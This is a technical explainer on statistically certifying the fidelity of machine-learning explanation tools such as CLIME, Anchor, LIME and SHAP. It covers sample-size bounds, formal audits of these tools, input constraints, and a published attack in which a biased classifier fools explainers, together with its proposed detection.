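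High thresholds require a small ε. With Anchor's usual threshold of 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee of passing applies only to surrogates with a fidelity of at least 1.05, which is impossible because fidelity can't exceed 1. At ε = 0.02, it applies to surrogates with a fidelity of at least 0.97, but the test takes 13,860 samples.

### What does the full procedure guarantee?

The main procedure, computeFidelity, first runs checkThreshold. If the result is True, computeFidelity returns ⊥, meaning no estimate. Otherwise, it runs AA′, an adaptation of AA to almost-uniform samples, and returns the resulting estimate ρ̂. AA′ uses 0.4ε as both its sampler tolerance and its estimation tolerance, and δ as its failure probability.

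Shrotri and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers two cases:

- If ρ ≤ γ − ε, computeFidelity returns ⊥ with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If ρ ≥ γ + ε, it returns an estimate with high probability, and this estimate is within a relative error ε of ρ except with probability at most δ.

A surrogate whose fidelity lies between γ − ε and γ + ε may or may not get an estimate. With the settings above, this range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. A surrogate with a fidelity of exactly 0.8 has roughly an even chance of getting an estimate. At 0.85, with a uniform sampler, the chance of getting no estimate is well under 1%. The estimate comes from fresh samples, so it is as trustworthy in this range as outside it, and the gap in the theorem doesn't make false certificates more likely.

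In the second case, each of the two steps can fail with probability δ. At δ = 0.05, the chance of getting an accurate estimate is therefore at least about 90%, but the chance of getting an inaccurate one is still at most 5%.

The two tolerances of 0.4ε have to add up to a total error of at most ε. The estimate is within a relative error of 0.4ε of ρ′, and ρ′ is within a factor of 1 + 0.4ε of ρ. So the estimate is at most

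(1 + 0.4ε)² · ρ = (1 + 0.8ε + 0.16ε²) · ρ

which is no more than (1 + ε)ρ as long as ε is at most 1.25. On the other side, it is at least ρ · (1 − 0.4ε)/(1 + 0.4ε), which is above (1 − ε)ρ for every positive ε. Two tolerances of 0.5ε would be slightly too much, since (1 + 0.5ε)² is 1 + ε + 0.25ε². The largest equal share that works for every ε up to 1 is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, which is probably why the paper uses 0.4.

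This argument holds only if AA works on almost-uniform samples. AA's guarantee requires only that the results be independent, identically distributed, and between 0 and 1, although Shrotri and colleagues write that AA requires perfectly uniform samples. With an uneven sampler, the mean that AA estimates is ρ′ instead of ρ, and the calculation above already accounts for this difference.

At a fidelity of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, AA with a tolerance of 0.04 takes about 5,400 samples, if AA′ uses the same constants. UniSamp needed 315 seconds per sample for one large formula. At that rate, drawing the 5,400 samples would take about 20 days on one processor core.

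Using Hoeffding's inequality for the second step takes fewer samples when the threshold is high. If ρ is above 0.7, a sampler tolerance of 0.04 leaves room for a further error of 0.06ρ, which is at least 0.042, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.042 with 1,046 samples. If ρ is 0.7 or less, checkThreshold accepts the surrogate with probability at most δ. So whatever ρ is, the chance of returning a wrong estimate is at most δ, as it is with AA′. AA is better at low thresholds, because the number of samples it needs grows roughly with 1/ρ, while the number the Hoeffding step needs grows with the inverse square of the lowest fidelity it has to cover.

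### Would newer estimators need fewer samples?

Mark Huber's Gamma Bernoulli approximation scheme (GBAS), from *An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013), needs far fewer samples than AA. It draws samples until k of them are successes, and for each sample it generates a waiting time from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The estimate is (k − 1)/M, where M is the sum of the waiting times.

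The total wait between one success and the next is exponentially distributed with mean 1/ρ. Changing ρ therefore only rescales M, and the relative error has the same distribution for every ρ. This lets a program compute the smallest k that achieves a given ε and δ in advance, without any preliminary estimates. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) gives k = 661 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

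However, the artificial waiting times add noise, which matters most for good explanations. When ρ is 0.9, the number of draws between successes hardly varies, but the variance of the waiting times is ten times as large. Huber's 2022 method uses GBAS only for a rough first estimate and then counts draws directly.

The table compares the expected number of samples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The AA figures use Jones's constants and assume accurate preliminary estimates. The Hoeffding figures apply only if the user already knows that the rate is at least the value shown. The last column uses the normal approximation, which provides no guarantee, to show roughly how many samples an ideal method would take.

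| True rate | AA | GBAS | Huber's two-stage method | Hoeffding with a known minimum | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,600 | 734 | 543 | 328 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 10,300 | 1,322 | 1,254 | 1,060 | 664 |
| 0.1 | 79,900 | 6,610 | 6,710 | 26,492 | 5,972 |

GBAS needs about a quarter to a twelfth as many samples as AA. The two-stage method improves on GBAS mainly at high rates and tight tolerances. At a rate of 0.9, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it needs less than a third as many samples. Either method could replace AA′ in CLIME, since both need only independent 0/1 results.

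Mnih and colleagues instead keep a confidence interval whose width depends on the variance observed so far, and stop sampling once the interval is narrow enough. In their tests on averages of uniform random numbers, AA never did better than this method, which they attribute to AA using samples to estimate intermediate quantities. With δ = 0.1, up to one run in ten could have missed the tolerance, but no run of any method did, which suggests that guarantees of this kind are quite conservative.

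Betting-based confidence sequences could need even fewer samples when an explanation is very good. Wu and Kawai leave them out of their review because the width of the interval isn't fixed in advance, but the idea is simple enough to try on CLIME's threshold test. Suppose we want to rule out a fidelity of 0.7 or less, and the sampler's error could make 0.7 look like 0.735. We start with $1 and multiply our money by 0.95/0.735, about 1.29, after every agreement, and by 0.05/0.265, about 0.19, after every disagreement. If the true agreement rate under the sampler is 0.735 or less, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1/20. So reaching $20 rules out a fidelity of 0.7 or less with δ = 0.05.

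Twelve agreements in a row are enough to reach $20. If the measured rate is 0.95, reaching $20 takes about 20 samples on average, compared with the 459 that checkThreshold always draws. This saving depends on the stakes, which are tuned to a rate of 0.95; at 0.85 the money would tend to shrink. A confidence sequence deals with this by betting against every possible rate at once and adjusting the stakes as results come in. The interval consists of the rates against which the bets have not yet reached 1/δ, and the user can stop at any time without losing the guarantee. If a surrogate's rate is close to the threshold, a decision could still take hundreds of samples or more.

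### What the sample sizes assume

All these sample sizes assume independent draws, but solutions within a UniGen2 batch are not independent. With batches of 11, 459 samples come from only 42 batches. In the worst case, every batch would show either complete agreement or complete disagreement, and the 459 samples would give no more information than 42 independent ones. Hoeffding's inequality and AA both accept any values between 0 and 1, so the guarantee still holds if each batch's average counts as one result, but checkThreshold then needs 459 batches. Wu and Kawai also describe a stopping rule for relative error that works without full independence, as long as earlier results don't change the expected value of the next one.

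The user must also choose the explanation before drawing the samples. If a program scores many rules on the same samples and keeps the best one, that rule's score is likely to be too high by chance. An applicant with twelve features has 299 possible rules of at most three conditions. At δ = 0.05, it takes 600 samples to show that one such rule, chosen beforehand, isn't overrated by more than five percentage points. Showing this for all 299 at once means dividing δ by 299, which raises the number to 1,740. In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) use the samples to search for a small set of features that determines the classifier's output with minimal error, and their guarantee allows for that search. CLIME avoids the problem by drawing fresh samples after fitting the surrogate.

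Repeated checks need a similar correction. Shrotri and colleagues encourage users to adjust φ and measure the fidelity again until they find a region where the surrogate does well. If a user plans twenty threshold checks and wants a 95% chance that none of them gives a wrong answer, they have to divide δ by 20. This doubles the samples per check from 459 to 918.

For numeric features, CLIME has to pick a random value from a bin before it can query the classifier, which affects what the estimate measures. Suppose an income bin runs from $30,000 to $50,000, the surrogate approves everyone in it, and the classifier approves only people who earn more than $40,000. If all incomes in the bin are equally likely, the two agree half the time. The statistical guarantee still holds, but the fidelity is an average over incomes as well as over solutions of φ, and drawing incomes differently would change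 it. A certificate for such data should therefore state how the tool chose the values.

φ also cannot restrict values within a bin. In the bank data that Shrotri and colleagues use, one constraint requires students to be younger than 35. If an age bin runs from 30 to 40, φ must either allow all students in that bin, including 38-year-olds, or forbid them all, including real students who are 32.

### When no failures turn up

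If an explanation fails on a share p of the inputs, n independent uniform samples will all miss the failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives the largest failure rate consistent with seeing no failures, which is about ln(1/δ)/n, or 3/n at δ = 0.05. After 459 samples without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.65%, which is about 8 × 10²⁷ inputs if there are 100 Boolean features and no constraint. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million samples, and no number of samples lowers it to zero.

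Estimating the failure rate with AA doesn't help, because at ε = δ = 0.05 its first stage runs until it has found 338 failures, so it never finishes if there are none. Proving that an explanation never fails requires a SAT solver and a formula for the classifier, which CLIME was designed to work without.

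## What did these checks show about existing explainers?

Two audits of the leading explainers, with several authors in common, appeared in 2019. One counted how often Anchor's rules hold for binarized neural networks. The other used a solver to look for exceptions to explanations of boosted trees. The explainers did badly in both audits, but how badly depends on which inputs one counts.

### Counting how often Anchor's rules hold

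Narodytska and colleagues used the three data sets from the original Anchor experiments. In "adult", the classifier predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. In "lending", it predicts whether a loan on the Lending Club website will turn out bad, and in "recidivism", whether people released from North Carolina prisons will reoffend. For each data set, they trained a small binarized network and ran Anchor on 300 random test inputs with its usual threshold of 0.95. They then measured each rule's precision by counting with ApproxMC3.

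Anchor reported an average precision above 0.99. The counted precision was much lower:

| Data set | Network accuracy | Variables / clauses in the formula | Mean gap, all combinations | Mean gap, near the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.82 | 50,000 / 202,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| lending | 0.83 | 21,000 / 80,000 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| recidivism | 0.63 | 75,000 / 290,000 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The fourth column covers every combination of feature values, and the last covers only inputs that differ from the explained one in at most half of the features the rule leaves open. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, Ignatiev's 2020 summary of both audits, gives the average counted precisions over all combinations as 0.67, 0.87 and 0.75.

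The proven error bound at these counter settings is too wide to confirm any of the gaps, so they are reliable only if ApproxMC3 is more accurate in practice than the bound guarantees. Narodytska and colleagues mention an alternative for unconstrained inputs that needs little computation, which is to fill in the open features at random and query the network. At 738 samples per rule, enough for an error of five percentage points, checking all 900 rules would take about 660,000 queries, which is quick for networks of this size.

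### Is Anchor overoptimistic?

Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchor's precision figures are somewhat too high. That doesn't follow, because Anchor and the counter measure different things. Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchor to change only the rule's features in each real row it samples, so the features the rule leaves open keep the correlations they have in real data. Alibi, a software library with its own version of Anchor, also samples the open features from existing data.

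The count gives every combination of feature values equal weight. The 2019 paper's census example has separate features for sex, marital status and being a husband, and treats any combination of them as plausible. For the rule "white and male", a never-married husband therefore counts as much as a married one.

In principle, this difference could account for the whole gap. For example, with twelve features of four values each, a rule that fixes two features leaves 4¹⁰ inputs, about a million. A validation set of 10,000 rows can supply at most 1% of those. If the network gives the predicted class to 99% of the inputs that Anchor can sample and to two thirds of the others, Anchor's 0.99 and the counted 0.67 are both correct.

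The original Anchor experiments suggest how much of the gap comes from Anchor overestimating its rules' precision on real data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on unseen rows and, for ordinary neural networks, found an average precision of 95.6% on adult, 96.7% on lending and 93.4% on recidivism. If the binarized networks behaved similarly, Anchor's 0.99 was two to six percentage points too high on real rows. That would account for between a tenth and a quarter of each gap, with the rest due to the different measure. This estimate is rough because the networks differ and because real rows that match a rule are not quite the same as rows edited to match it.

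(The same experiment has a figure for LIME. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied each LIME surrogate to every test row, it agreed with the classifier on 66% to 81% of them, depending on the data set and classifier. That is a harsh test for a tool that only tries to be right near one input.)

Counting only inputs near the explained one doesn't remove the problem. With ten open features of four values each and a limit of five changes, about three quarters of the allowed inputs change exactly five features, and nothing requires the five new values to be compatible. The limit cut the gap by 0.14 on adult but by only 0.04 on recidivism, and neither figure measures Anchor's error alone.

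Scoring the same rules in three ways would separate the two effects: the precision Anchor reported, the precision on fresh rows edited in Anchor's way, and the precision over all combinations. The drop from the first score to the second is due to optimism, and the drop from the second to the third is due to the difference in measure. The 2019 study has only the first and third scores. Estimating the second to the same accuracy of five points would take about 220,000 queries per data set.

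### Giving Anchor uniform samples

Another way to separate the effects is to change what Anchor samples. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchor twice on each of seven decision trees, once with the training rows and once with rows drawn uniformly from all feature combinations. It scored both sets of rules by their exact precision over all combinations. Exact scoring is easy for a tree because every input follows exactly one path, and the number of inputs on a path is the product of the numbers of values each feature can take on that path.

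They also searched for the shortest explanation with a precision of at least 95%, using a solver. Precision and length in the table are averages over up to 500 inputs per data set:

| Data set | Anchor's precision, training rows | Anchor's precision, uniform rows | Anchor's rule length, uniform rows | Shortest explanation with 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 76.8% | 93.7% | 10.0 | 6.2 |
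| dermatology | 32.9% | 87.2% | 13.1 | 4.1 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 69.4% | 97.3% | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| letter | 71.3% | 66.3% | 13.7 | 8.0 |
| soybean | 33.6% | 75.0% | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| spambase | 63.3% | 65.3% | 28.0 | 3.7 |
| texture | 32.2% | 31.6% | 17.5 | 5.4 |

On adult, the only data set this experiment shares with the 2019 study, uniform samples reduced Anchor's shortfall against its 95% target from 18.2 points to 1.3. Results also improved greatly on dermatology, soybean and the chess endgames, so the mismatch of measures was a large part of the problem there too.

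On letter, spambase and texture, uniform samples barely changed Anchor's precision or lowered it slightly. This is evidence against Anchor, because its guarantee should have applied. If each rule reaches 95% precision with probability 95%, the average should be at least about 90%, but four of the seven averages are 75% or lower. The trees were also simple enough for short rules. On spambase, explanations with fewer than four features reached the target on average, while Anchor used 28 features and got 65.3%.

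The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but the researchers point out that Anchor's code can generate samples that don't belong to the distribution it was given, which would undermine the guarantee. They also found that Anchor's rules often include features that the tree never tested on its way to the prediction. On texture, such features made up more than 80% of the average rule.

So the charge of overoptimism is only partly fair. Much of the 2019 gap probably comes from testing Anchor on inputs it was not meant to cover, but on some data sets it misses its target even when tested on the inputs it was meant to cover.

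A longer version of the tree study, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), also shows how to compute exact precision for naive Bayes classifiers, which add up one number per feature and compare the total with a threshold. The method takes the features one at a time and counts the ways to reach each total. For example, with four features that can each be 1, 2 or 3, a classifier that requires a total of at least 8 accepts 50 of the 81 inputs. The researchers didn't score Anchor on these classifiers, but this method makes it possible to do so without a general-purpose counter.

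### Searching for a single exception

Ignatiev and colleagues checked whether an explanation of a boosted-tree classifier ever fails. Such a classifier has several trees for each class. Each tree contributes a score, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest total. The researchers wrote each path through a tree as a condition: if an input passes the tests on the path, the tree's score equals the number at the end of the path. Further equations add up the scores for each class.

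Checking an explanation then takes one call to a solver that can handle arithmetic, which either finds an exception or proves there is none.

In the pit viper and toad example, the animal classifier has one small tree per class and uses only seven features: tail, feathers, six legs, fins, backbone, milk and venom. Anchor's rule for "reptile" does not fix the values of venom or tail. Removing venom lowers the reptile score from 0.029 to −0.044, and removing the tail raises the amphibian score from −0.055 to 0.008, so the prediction changes to amphibian. Two of Anchor's four conditions, on hair and teeth, concern features that the classifier never uses.

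For the audit itself, Ignatiev and colleagues trained classifiers with 50 trees per class on five data sets. Two of these were new: "compas", on criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and "german", on credit risk. They explained every distinct input, 15,467 in all. An explanation was incorrect if the solver found an exception, redundant if it never failed but had a condition to spare, and correct if it never failed and needed every condition. Ignatiev's summary adds results for SHAP, a tool that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Each cell gives the percentages that were incorrect, redundant and correct:

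| Data set | Anchor | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 80.5 / 1.6 / 17.9 | 61.3 / 7.9 / 30.8 | 70.7 / 10.2 / 19.1 |
| lending | 3.0 / 0.0 / 97.0 | 24.0 / 0.4 / 75.6 | 17.0 / 2.5 / 80.5 |
| recidivism | 99.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 94.1 / 4.6 / 1.3 | 85.9 / 7.9 / 6.2 |
| compas | 84.4 / 1.7 / 13.9 | 71.9 / 20.6 / 7.5 | 60.4 / 27.8 / 11.8 |
| german | 99.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 85.3 / 14.6 / 0.1 | 63.0 / 37.0 / 0.0 |

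On four of the five data sets, most explanations from all three tools had at least one exception. The checks averaged under 0.2 seconds per explanation on every data set except german, where they averaged 1.3 seconds.

The figures for LIME and SHAP need careful interpretation because neither tool is presented as finding features that are enough to force the prediction. The researchers treated each tool's top features that way to test them. They also helped LIME by setting the number of features it returned, based on an explanation they had already proved correct.

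Lending is the exception because its predictions are simple. An explanation that never fails needs an average of only 1.4 features on lending, compared with 9.0 on german. Ribeiro and colleagues had already noticed that a very high or very low credit score alone determines a lending prediction.

### How can a rule with 99% precision be incorrect?

A single exception makes an explanation incorrect in this audit, and even a precise rule can have many. For example, a rule that leaves about a million inputs and has a precision of 0.99 has about 10,500 exceptions. The 99.4% of recidivism rules that failed could therefore have had a typical precision of 0.99 or 0.50.

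Anchor's original paper supports both readings. Its formal definition allows exceptions, but in its informal description, changes to the other feature values "do not matter".

When few explanations fail the strict check, the result also gives a useful lower bound on average precision. On lending, the solver proved that 97% of Anchor's rules for boosted trees never fail, so the average precision of all the rules over all combinations must be at least 0.97. For the binarized network on the same data set, the counted average was 0.87. The audits covered explanations of different sets of inputs but used the same data preparation, so much of the difference in Anchor's precision probably comes from the classifier being explained.

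Explainers also do better on the strict check when impossible inputs no longer count as exceptions. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, about 40% of SHAP's explanations were correct on most data sets without background knowledge about which inputs are possible, and about 80% were correct with it. Anchor and LIME were often below 20% without it, but with it Anchor mostly exceeded 60% and LIME mostly exceeded 40%.

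*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), a critical review of the field, acknowledges that these results are less negative but still describes such explainers as unlikely to help people trust AI. That judgement seems too strong for rules with a stated threshold, because the review tests Anchor by checking whether its rules have any exceptions.

### Audits since 2025

The figures so far show how these tools performed several years ago, mostly on small tabular classifiers. Three newer comparisons with provably correct explanations are covered below, but they don't measure precision.

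*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) compares Anchor with an exact method for linear classifiers that can decline to answer. It measures only running time and explanation length, on the grounds that the exact explanations are correct by construction. It therefore doesn't show how often Anchor was wrong.

*Extending XReason* (2025) compares how SHAP, LIME and a formal method rank the features behind predictions about network intrusions. The average rank correlation with the formal method was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. These low correlations are weak evidence of error in SHAP or LIME, because a feature can contribute a lot to a score without belonging to a particular minimal set that forces the prediction.

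*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a neural-network verifier to check explanations of image classifiers. Each explanation is a set of pixels, and it passes if no change to the other pixels, up to a fixed size, can alter the predicted class. In tests on 100 images per data set, explanations from Anchor, a sampling-based tool, passed for 25 handwritten digits, 3 small photographs and 17 traffic signs. Those from SIS, another sampling-based tool, passed for 22, 0 and 6.

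These exceptions all lie close to the original image, so they are harder to dismiss than an impossible input such as a never-married husband. They may still be patterns of noise that no camera would produce. Anchor's original method for images doesn't test such noise, because it covers the hidden patches with parts of other pictures. Anchor took about a second or less per image, while the verified explanations took an average of two minutes for a digit, twenty minutes for a photograph and nearly three hours for a traffic sign.

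## Which inputs should be counted?

An impossible input, such as a husband who has never married, lowers an explanation's score only if the input constraint φ allows that input. The user has to choose φ, commonly by excluding records that break some rule, keeping only a subgroup, or keeping only inputs close to the one being explained.

### Rules for valid records

Integrity rules exclude records that should not exist. Deutch and Frost (2019), in *Constraints-based explanations of classifications*, take such rules from the structure of the database or from an expert. They wrote four for a Portuguese bank's client data, which Shrotri and colleagues reuse to test CLIME:

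- The number of earlier contacts is zero exactly when the time since the last contact is undefined.
- The number of earlier contacts is zero exactly when the outcome of the last campaign is unknown.
- A student is unmarried and younger than 35.
- A client with an administrative job has a secondary education.

The two rules about contacts follow from what the columns mean. The other two are generalisations about people, and real clients break at least one of them. In *banking marketing*, a copy of the data on Hugging Face, 14 of the first 100 clients have administrative jobs. Of these 14, one has a primary education, one has a tertiary education, and one has "unknown" in that column. A certificate that uses the rule about administrative jobs doesn't cover these three, although the classifier still has to make predictions about clients like them.

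Integrity rules also allow many inputs that are possible but unlikely. An 18-year-old retired client with a university degree breaks none of the four rules, and a plain count gives that client the same weight as a 45-year-old technician.

Rules that tie features together also create many versions of the same explanation. "No earlier contacts", "time since contact undefined" and "last outcome unknown" hold for the same allowed clients. A rule explanation can therefore use any one, any two or all three of these conditions, which makes seven versions with identical precision. With ten such groups of three, it would have 7¹⁰ versions, about 280 million. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024) shows that ignoring dependencies between features can produce exponentially more explanations, many of them redundant. As a remedy, it proposes comparing explanations by the set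 of inputs they cover.

### Subgroups and neighbourhoods

A user may care only about a subgroup, such as men without a college degree, and count only inputs from it. The resulting score applies only to that subgroup. The restriction can also hide the reason for a decision, because a feature that no longer varies can't show up as important. Suppose a classifier decides purely by race and the constraint φ allows only white applicants. The classifier gives all of them the same class, so a surrogate that always predicts this class has 100% fidelity without using race.

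A distance limit restricts the count to inputs similar to the one being explained. The usual measure is Hamming distance, the number of features on which two inputs differ. With twelve yes-or-no features, 79 inputs lie within distance 2 of a given input (including the input itself) and 1,586 lie within distance 5. For text, Shrotri and colleagues similarly suggest requiring at least k of the original words to remain, so that the tool doesn't fit its surrogate to nearly empty sentences. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024) applies distance limits to explanations that must hold without exception, which makes the proofs feasible for moderately complex classifiers.

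Limiting the number of changes can also make explanations easier to read. Deutch and Frost, in *Explaining White-box Classifications to Data Scientists*, look for the smallest change to a photograph that stops a neural network from recognising a meerkat. With no constraints, the smallest change alters every pixel slightly, which explains nothing. When they allow only 1% of the pixels to change, most of the changes fall around the animal's head and torso.

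However, Hamming distance treats all changes as equally large. Moving a client into the next age bracket counts as much as changing the client's sex, and the result may be a client who could not exist. Integrity rules exclude impossible clients, but combined with a distance limit they can also exclude possible ones. Under the bank's rules, a client with no contact history can acquire one only by changing three features at once, so a limit of two changes would rule this out.

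### CLIME's case studies

Shrotri and colleagues trained ten random forests on the bank data, with an average accuracy of 90%, to predict whether a client will open a term deposit. They then explained predictions of refusal for clients whom the bank had never contacted before, 100 for each forest, and averaged the fidelity:

| Allowed inputs | Average fidelity | Top five features |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.90 | earlier contacts, time since last contact, call length, last outcome, housing loan |
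| Those that obey the integrity rules | 0.89 | not reported |
| Those that obey the rules and have no earlier contact | 0.98 | age, type of phone, call length, personal loan, month |

The integrity rules hardly changed the score, but they changed the explanations. Without the rules, the top five features in one example included all three about contact history. With the rules, only the time since the last contact remained, and the other two places went to the number of calls in the current campaign and the personal loan. This is probably because φ makes the three contact-history features nearly interchangeable, so a linear surrogate needs only one of them.

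Restricting φ to clients without earlier contact raised the average fidelity to 0.98 and removed all three contact features from the explanations. The removal is correct behaviour, as Shrotri and colleagues say, but it was bound to happen once φ fixed those features. Whether the new explanations are more useful depends on what the user wants to know. If a forest predicts refusal largely because the bank has never called the client before, only the unconstrained explanation can give that reason.

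The score of 0.98 is also hard to judge without a baseline. None of the first 100 clients in Hugging Face's copy had been contacted before, and 97 of them refused the deposit. If the forests predict refusal for 98% of the inputs that φ allows, a surrogate that always predicts refusal would score 0.98 too. Neither of CLIME's case studies reports the score of such a surrogate.

The other case study used the census data, with ten forests that were 83% accurate on average. Fidelity averaged 0.68 for men without a college degree. It rose to 0.98 when Shrotri and colleagues also required capital gains and losses to be unknown, and they concluded that the user can be confident in the explanations.

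That confidence should extend only to the smaller space. Each of the two capital features has the categories "unknown", "low" and "high", so fixing both leaves a ninth of the earlier combinations, or a quarter if φ gives each feature a single bit. CLIME also fits a new surrogate to each space, so the higher score doesn't mean that one explanation improved. The low score suggests that capital gains and losses affect the forests' predictions in ways that a short linear surrogate misses, and the surrogates that score 0.98 can't include either feature.

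### Refining until the score is high

Shrotri and colleagues recommend narrowing φ in this way whenever the score is too low. If the surrogate agrees with the classifier on the input being explained, this always succeeds eventually, because a φ that allows only that input gives a fidelity of 100%. So a high score after several refinements means little unless the certificate also states how much of the original input space φ still allows.

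This can be stated as a share of the combinations or as a share of real records, and the two can differ widely. If each feature about contact history is a single bit, clients with no earlier contact make up half of the combinations that obey the bank's rules, but they make up all of the first 100 clients in the file. The bank called those 100 clients on a single day in May.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk of a false pass. Suppose a user tries twenty surrogates that should all fail, and each check wrongly passes one with probability δ = 5%. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Planning for twenty attempts and dividing δ by 20 keeps this chance to at most 5%, but doubles the samples needed per check. Planning for 400 attempts would only triple the original number.

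A user who doesn't know how many attempts to plan for can give the i-th attempt a failure probability of δ/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most δ however long the search lasts, and the twentieth attempt needs about three times as many samples as a single check would. The shrinking space is a more serious objection than this statistical problem, which moderately more samples can fix as long as every check uses fresh ones.

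Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, reverse the procedure by fixing the explanation and the required fidelity, then searching for the largest box around the input in which the explanation meets that requirement. The search widens the box when it finds no failure and narrows it when it does. The result is the size of the box, which users can use to compare explanations.

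Their requirement is stricter than an average. Fidelity here is a score for each single input, and every input in the box has to reach the threshold. Sampling can't prove this, so the guarantee allows a margin. For Q uniform samples from a region, the probability of finding an input within ε of the worst score is at least

1 − exp(−Q · F)

where F is the share of the region that scores that badly. If F is 1%, a thousand samples miss these inputs with probability at most e⁻¹⁰, about 0.005%. If F is one in 100,000, the bound guarantees only a 1% chance of finding one. Dhurandhar and colleagues also have a method that concentrates its queries around the worst inputs found so far, which helps when failures are clustered.

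A box includes every combination of values within its sides, even combinations that no real client has, so it still leaves the problem of realism unsolved.

### A classifier that behaves well when tested

So far, unrealistic inputs have only distorted the score. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, show that a dishonest developer can exploit them. They imagine a company that wants to use a biased classifier and has to let a regulator query it. The company combines three programs:

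1. A biased classifier, which decides by race alone.
2. An innocuous classifier, which decides by a feature unrelated to race.
3. A detector, which judges whether an input is a real record or an artificial one.

The combined classifier returns the biased decision if the detector classifies the input as real, and the innocuous decision otherwise. To build the detector, Slack and colleagues perturb real records as an explainer would and train a random forest to distinguish the originals from the altered copies. The two are fairly easy to tell apart because perturbation produces unusual combinations of values.

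They tested the attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For the loan applicants, the biased classifier used gender. When the innocuous classifier used a single feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every tested defendant and community and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP ranked it first for 84% of the defendants, all of the communities and 85% of the loan applicants. On unseen real records, the classifiers built to fool LIME still made the biased decision every time. Those built to fool SHAP did so for 75% to 91% of records.

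The attack works even with an imperfect detector. LIME was very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, exceeded 0.8. Changing how quickly LIME's weights fall with distance didn't weaken the attack.

The reason is LIME's sampling. With twelve numeric features, each cut into four equally full bins, a fresh draw changes a feature's bin three times in four. A perturbed copy therefore differs from the original in nine features on average, and only about one copy in 27,000 differs in two or fewer. LIME's default weights fall too slowly with distance to correct for this.

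Measuring LIME's fidelity more accurately wouldn't help. Suppose one combination in a million looks like a real record. The combined classifier uses the innocuous feature on all the others, so a surrogate that follows this feature has a fidelity of at least 99.9999% over all combinations, and a certificate stating that figure would be correct.

Shrotri and colleagues say that fidelity alone can't expose the attack because the problem lies in the classifier, not the explanation. That seems too general, because fidelity measured on real records would expose it. Of the defendants, 51.4% are African-American, so a yes-or-no feature unrelated to race would agree with a race-based decision for between 48.6% and 51.4% of them, however common the feature is. The surrogate would therefore be wrong about roughly half of the real defendants. The attack goes unnoticed only when the score covers mostly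 artificial inputs.

CLIME's test uses the same idea. Shrotri and colleagues expected the detector to struggle with artificial inputs that closely resemble real records, so they wrote a φ that allows only inputs within Hamming distance h of each of the explained record's three nearest neighbours in the data. On the defendants' data, race was the top feature for 60% of the explained records at h = 2. At h = 5 and above, the innocuous feature almost always ranked first. LIME ranked the innocuous feature first in all 200 explanations. For a classifier without the trick, the top features hardly changed with h, so a ranking that changes sharply with h may indicate the trick.

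It is only a warning sign, because a classifier that was not built to deceive can also rely on different features near an input and far from it. An attacker who expects this test could train the detector on inputs that are only one or two changes away from real records. Shrotri and colleagues accept that more sophisticated attacks may work.

However, the attacker is limited because a record with one or two changes may match another real person's record. A detector that treats such records as artificial will also misclassify some real people, who will then get the innocuous decision. Hiding the bias better therefore means applying it to fewer people, at least when real records fill the space densely. The attacker is less constrained when the data has many features.

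### Every combination or every likely case?

A uniform count gives the share of possible inputs on which an explanation is right. A bank will usually care more about the share of its clients for whom it is right. The two shares can differ greatly, which probably explains most of the gap between Anchor's own precision figures and those obtained by counting.

Uniform precision is still useful because it can expose failures that affect few real clients. Suppose a rule fails for every member of a group that makes up 1% of clients and holds for everyone else. Its precision on real clients is 99%, so few people would investigate the failures. If belonging to the group is one of four values of a feature that the rule leaves open, the uniform precision is only 75%. A uniform count also needs no data and doesn't change when the clientele does. However, uniform precision isn't the probability that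 the rule will hold for a client the bank actually sees.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, distinguish distributions that treat the features as independent from empirical distributions, which come from a fixed data set and preserve its correlations. They note that approximating the true distribution is often infeasible, so a data set has to stand in for it.

But the data soon runs out. The bank file has 45,211 rows, but its nine categorical input columns alone allow 165,888 combinations, so most combinations never appear. A rule must match 1.6% of the rows to supply the 738 samples needed for an error of at most five percentage points, and many rules with several conditions won't. Even when a rule matches enough rows, the estimate describes only clients the bank called between 2008 and 2010.

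Weighted counting is a compromise in which common values count for more, but rare combinations still count. The user gives each feature value a weight, and the weight of an input is the product of the weights of its values. Precision is then the total weight of the matching inputs that get the predicted class, divided by the total weight of all matching inputs. Shrotri and colleagues describe extending CLIME to weighted sampling as straightforward.

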